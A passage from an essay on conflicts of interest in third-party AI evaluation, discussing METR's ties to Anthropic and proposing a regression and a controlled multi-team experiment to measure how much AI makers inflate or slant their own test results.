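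Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this objection and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Even Bero and Grundy's narrow definition of the term covers reviewing a friend's work.

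METR's reviews have been fairly critical of Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that friendships with people at the company have not prevented criticism. The friendships may still have made the reviews milder, and nobody knows what reviewers without them would have written. Some evaluators also took up this work because they worry about AI, which could make them too critical.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well as the company, and a company would gain less from hiring friendly evaluators. But companies have legitimate secrets. Six weeks after Cotra's article, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

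Access and openness also do not make results comparable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the need for expertise and repeatable tests. Repeating a test may require the model's weights and the software around it, because better software can let a weaker model beat a stronger one.

Evaluators also need funding from someone other than the company they are testing. Freedman and Hadfield support licensed verifiers. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support and fund evaluators inside companies. These evaluators could keep a list of every major test a company plans and runs, which would give AI testing some of the benefits of trial registration, even if the details of the most dangerous tests stayed private.

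### A study that would measure the effect

Researchers could begin with public scores, using Oostrom's method of comparing results for the same products under different sponsors. They would collect every published score for the same model on the same test and estimate:

score = baseline for this model on this test + β × tested by its maker + settings + error

β is how much higher the maker's scores are than other testers' scores. This comparison would need no company's permission, but it would cover only published results and would work only if testers reported their settings, such as the number of attempts and the amount of computing used.

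Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which several AI companies supplied models. For each model, the organisers would recruit teams from its maker, rival companies and independent groups. All the teams would run the same tests with the same access, time and computing power. They would register their plans, and software outside their control would record every run. Each team would then write a report as if for publication.

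| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| All recorded runs by the maker's teams and by other teams | An effect of how the teams ran the tests, through skill or bias |
| A team's full record and the scores in its report | Selective reporting |
| A team's conclusions and those of readers who see the full record but do not know who ran the tests | Slanted wording |

Researchers can use AI tests to separate skill from bias in a way they can't with psychotherapy trials. Testers' skill should raise scores on both useful and dangerous abilities, whereas a desire to make their company look good should raise scores on useful abilities and lower scores on dangerous ones. Suppose the maker's teams get scores 6 points higher than independent teams do on a useful ability and 2 points higher on a dangerous one. If skill and bias each have the same strength on both tests, skill adds 4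 points to each score, while bias adds 2 points on the useful ability and subtracts 2 on the dangerous one. Someone who saw only the dangerous-ability scores might think the maker's teams were unusually candid, since they reported more danger than the independent teams did.

Before each test, the company should state privately which result it would prefer, because companies sometimes welcome an alarming result. Teams from rival companies would provide another check, since they may be just as skilled but have different preferences.

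The experiment would need many teams. If the teams' scores on each test varied by a standard deviation of 4 points for reasons unrelated to bias, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point bias would require about 32 teams from the makers and 32 independent teams, so each company would have to supply several teams. Giving each team more runs would not solve this, because much of the variation would come from differences between teams.

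Testers who know every run is being recorded may also behave better than usual. To avoid this, companies could routinely record all their tests, and an auditor could later compare a random sample with what the companies published.

Competing AI companies have already accepted a common evaluator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risks from AI agents they were using internally. But a company that expected the experiment to expose bias in its tests would have the most reason to refuse, so results from volunteers would probably understate the effect.
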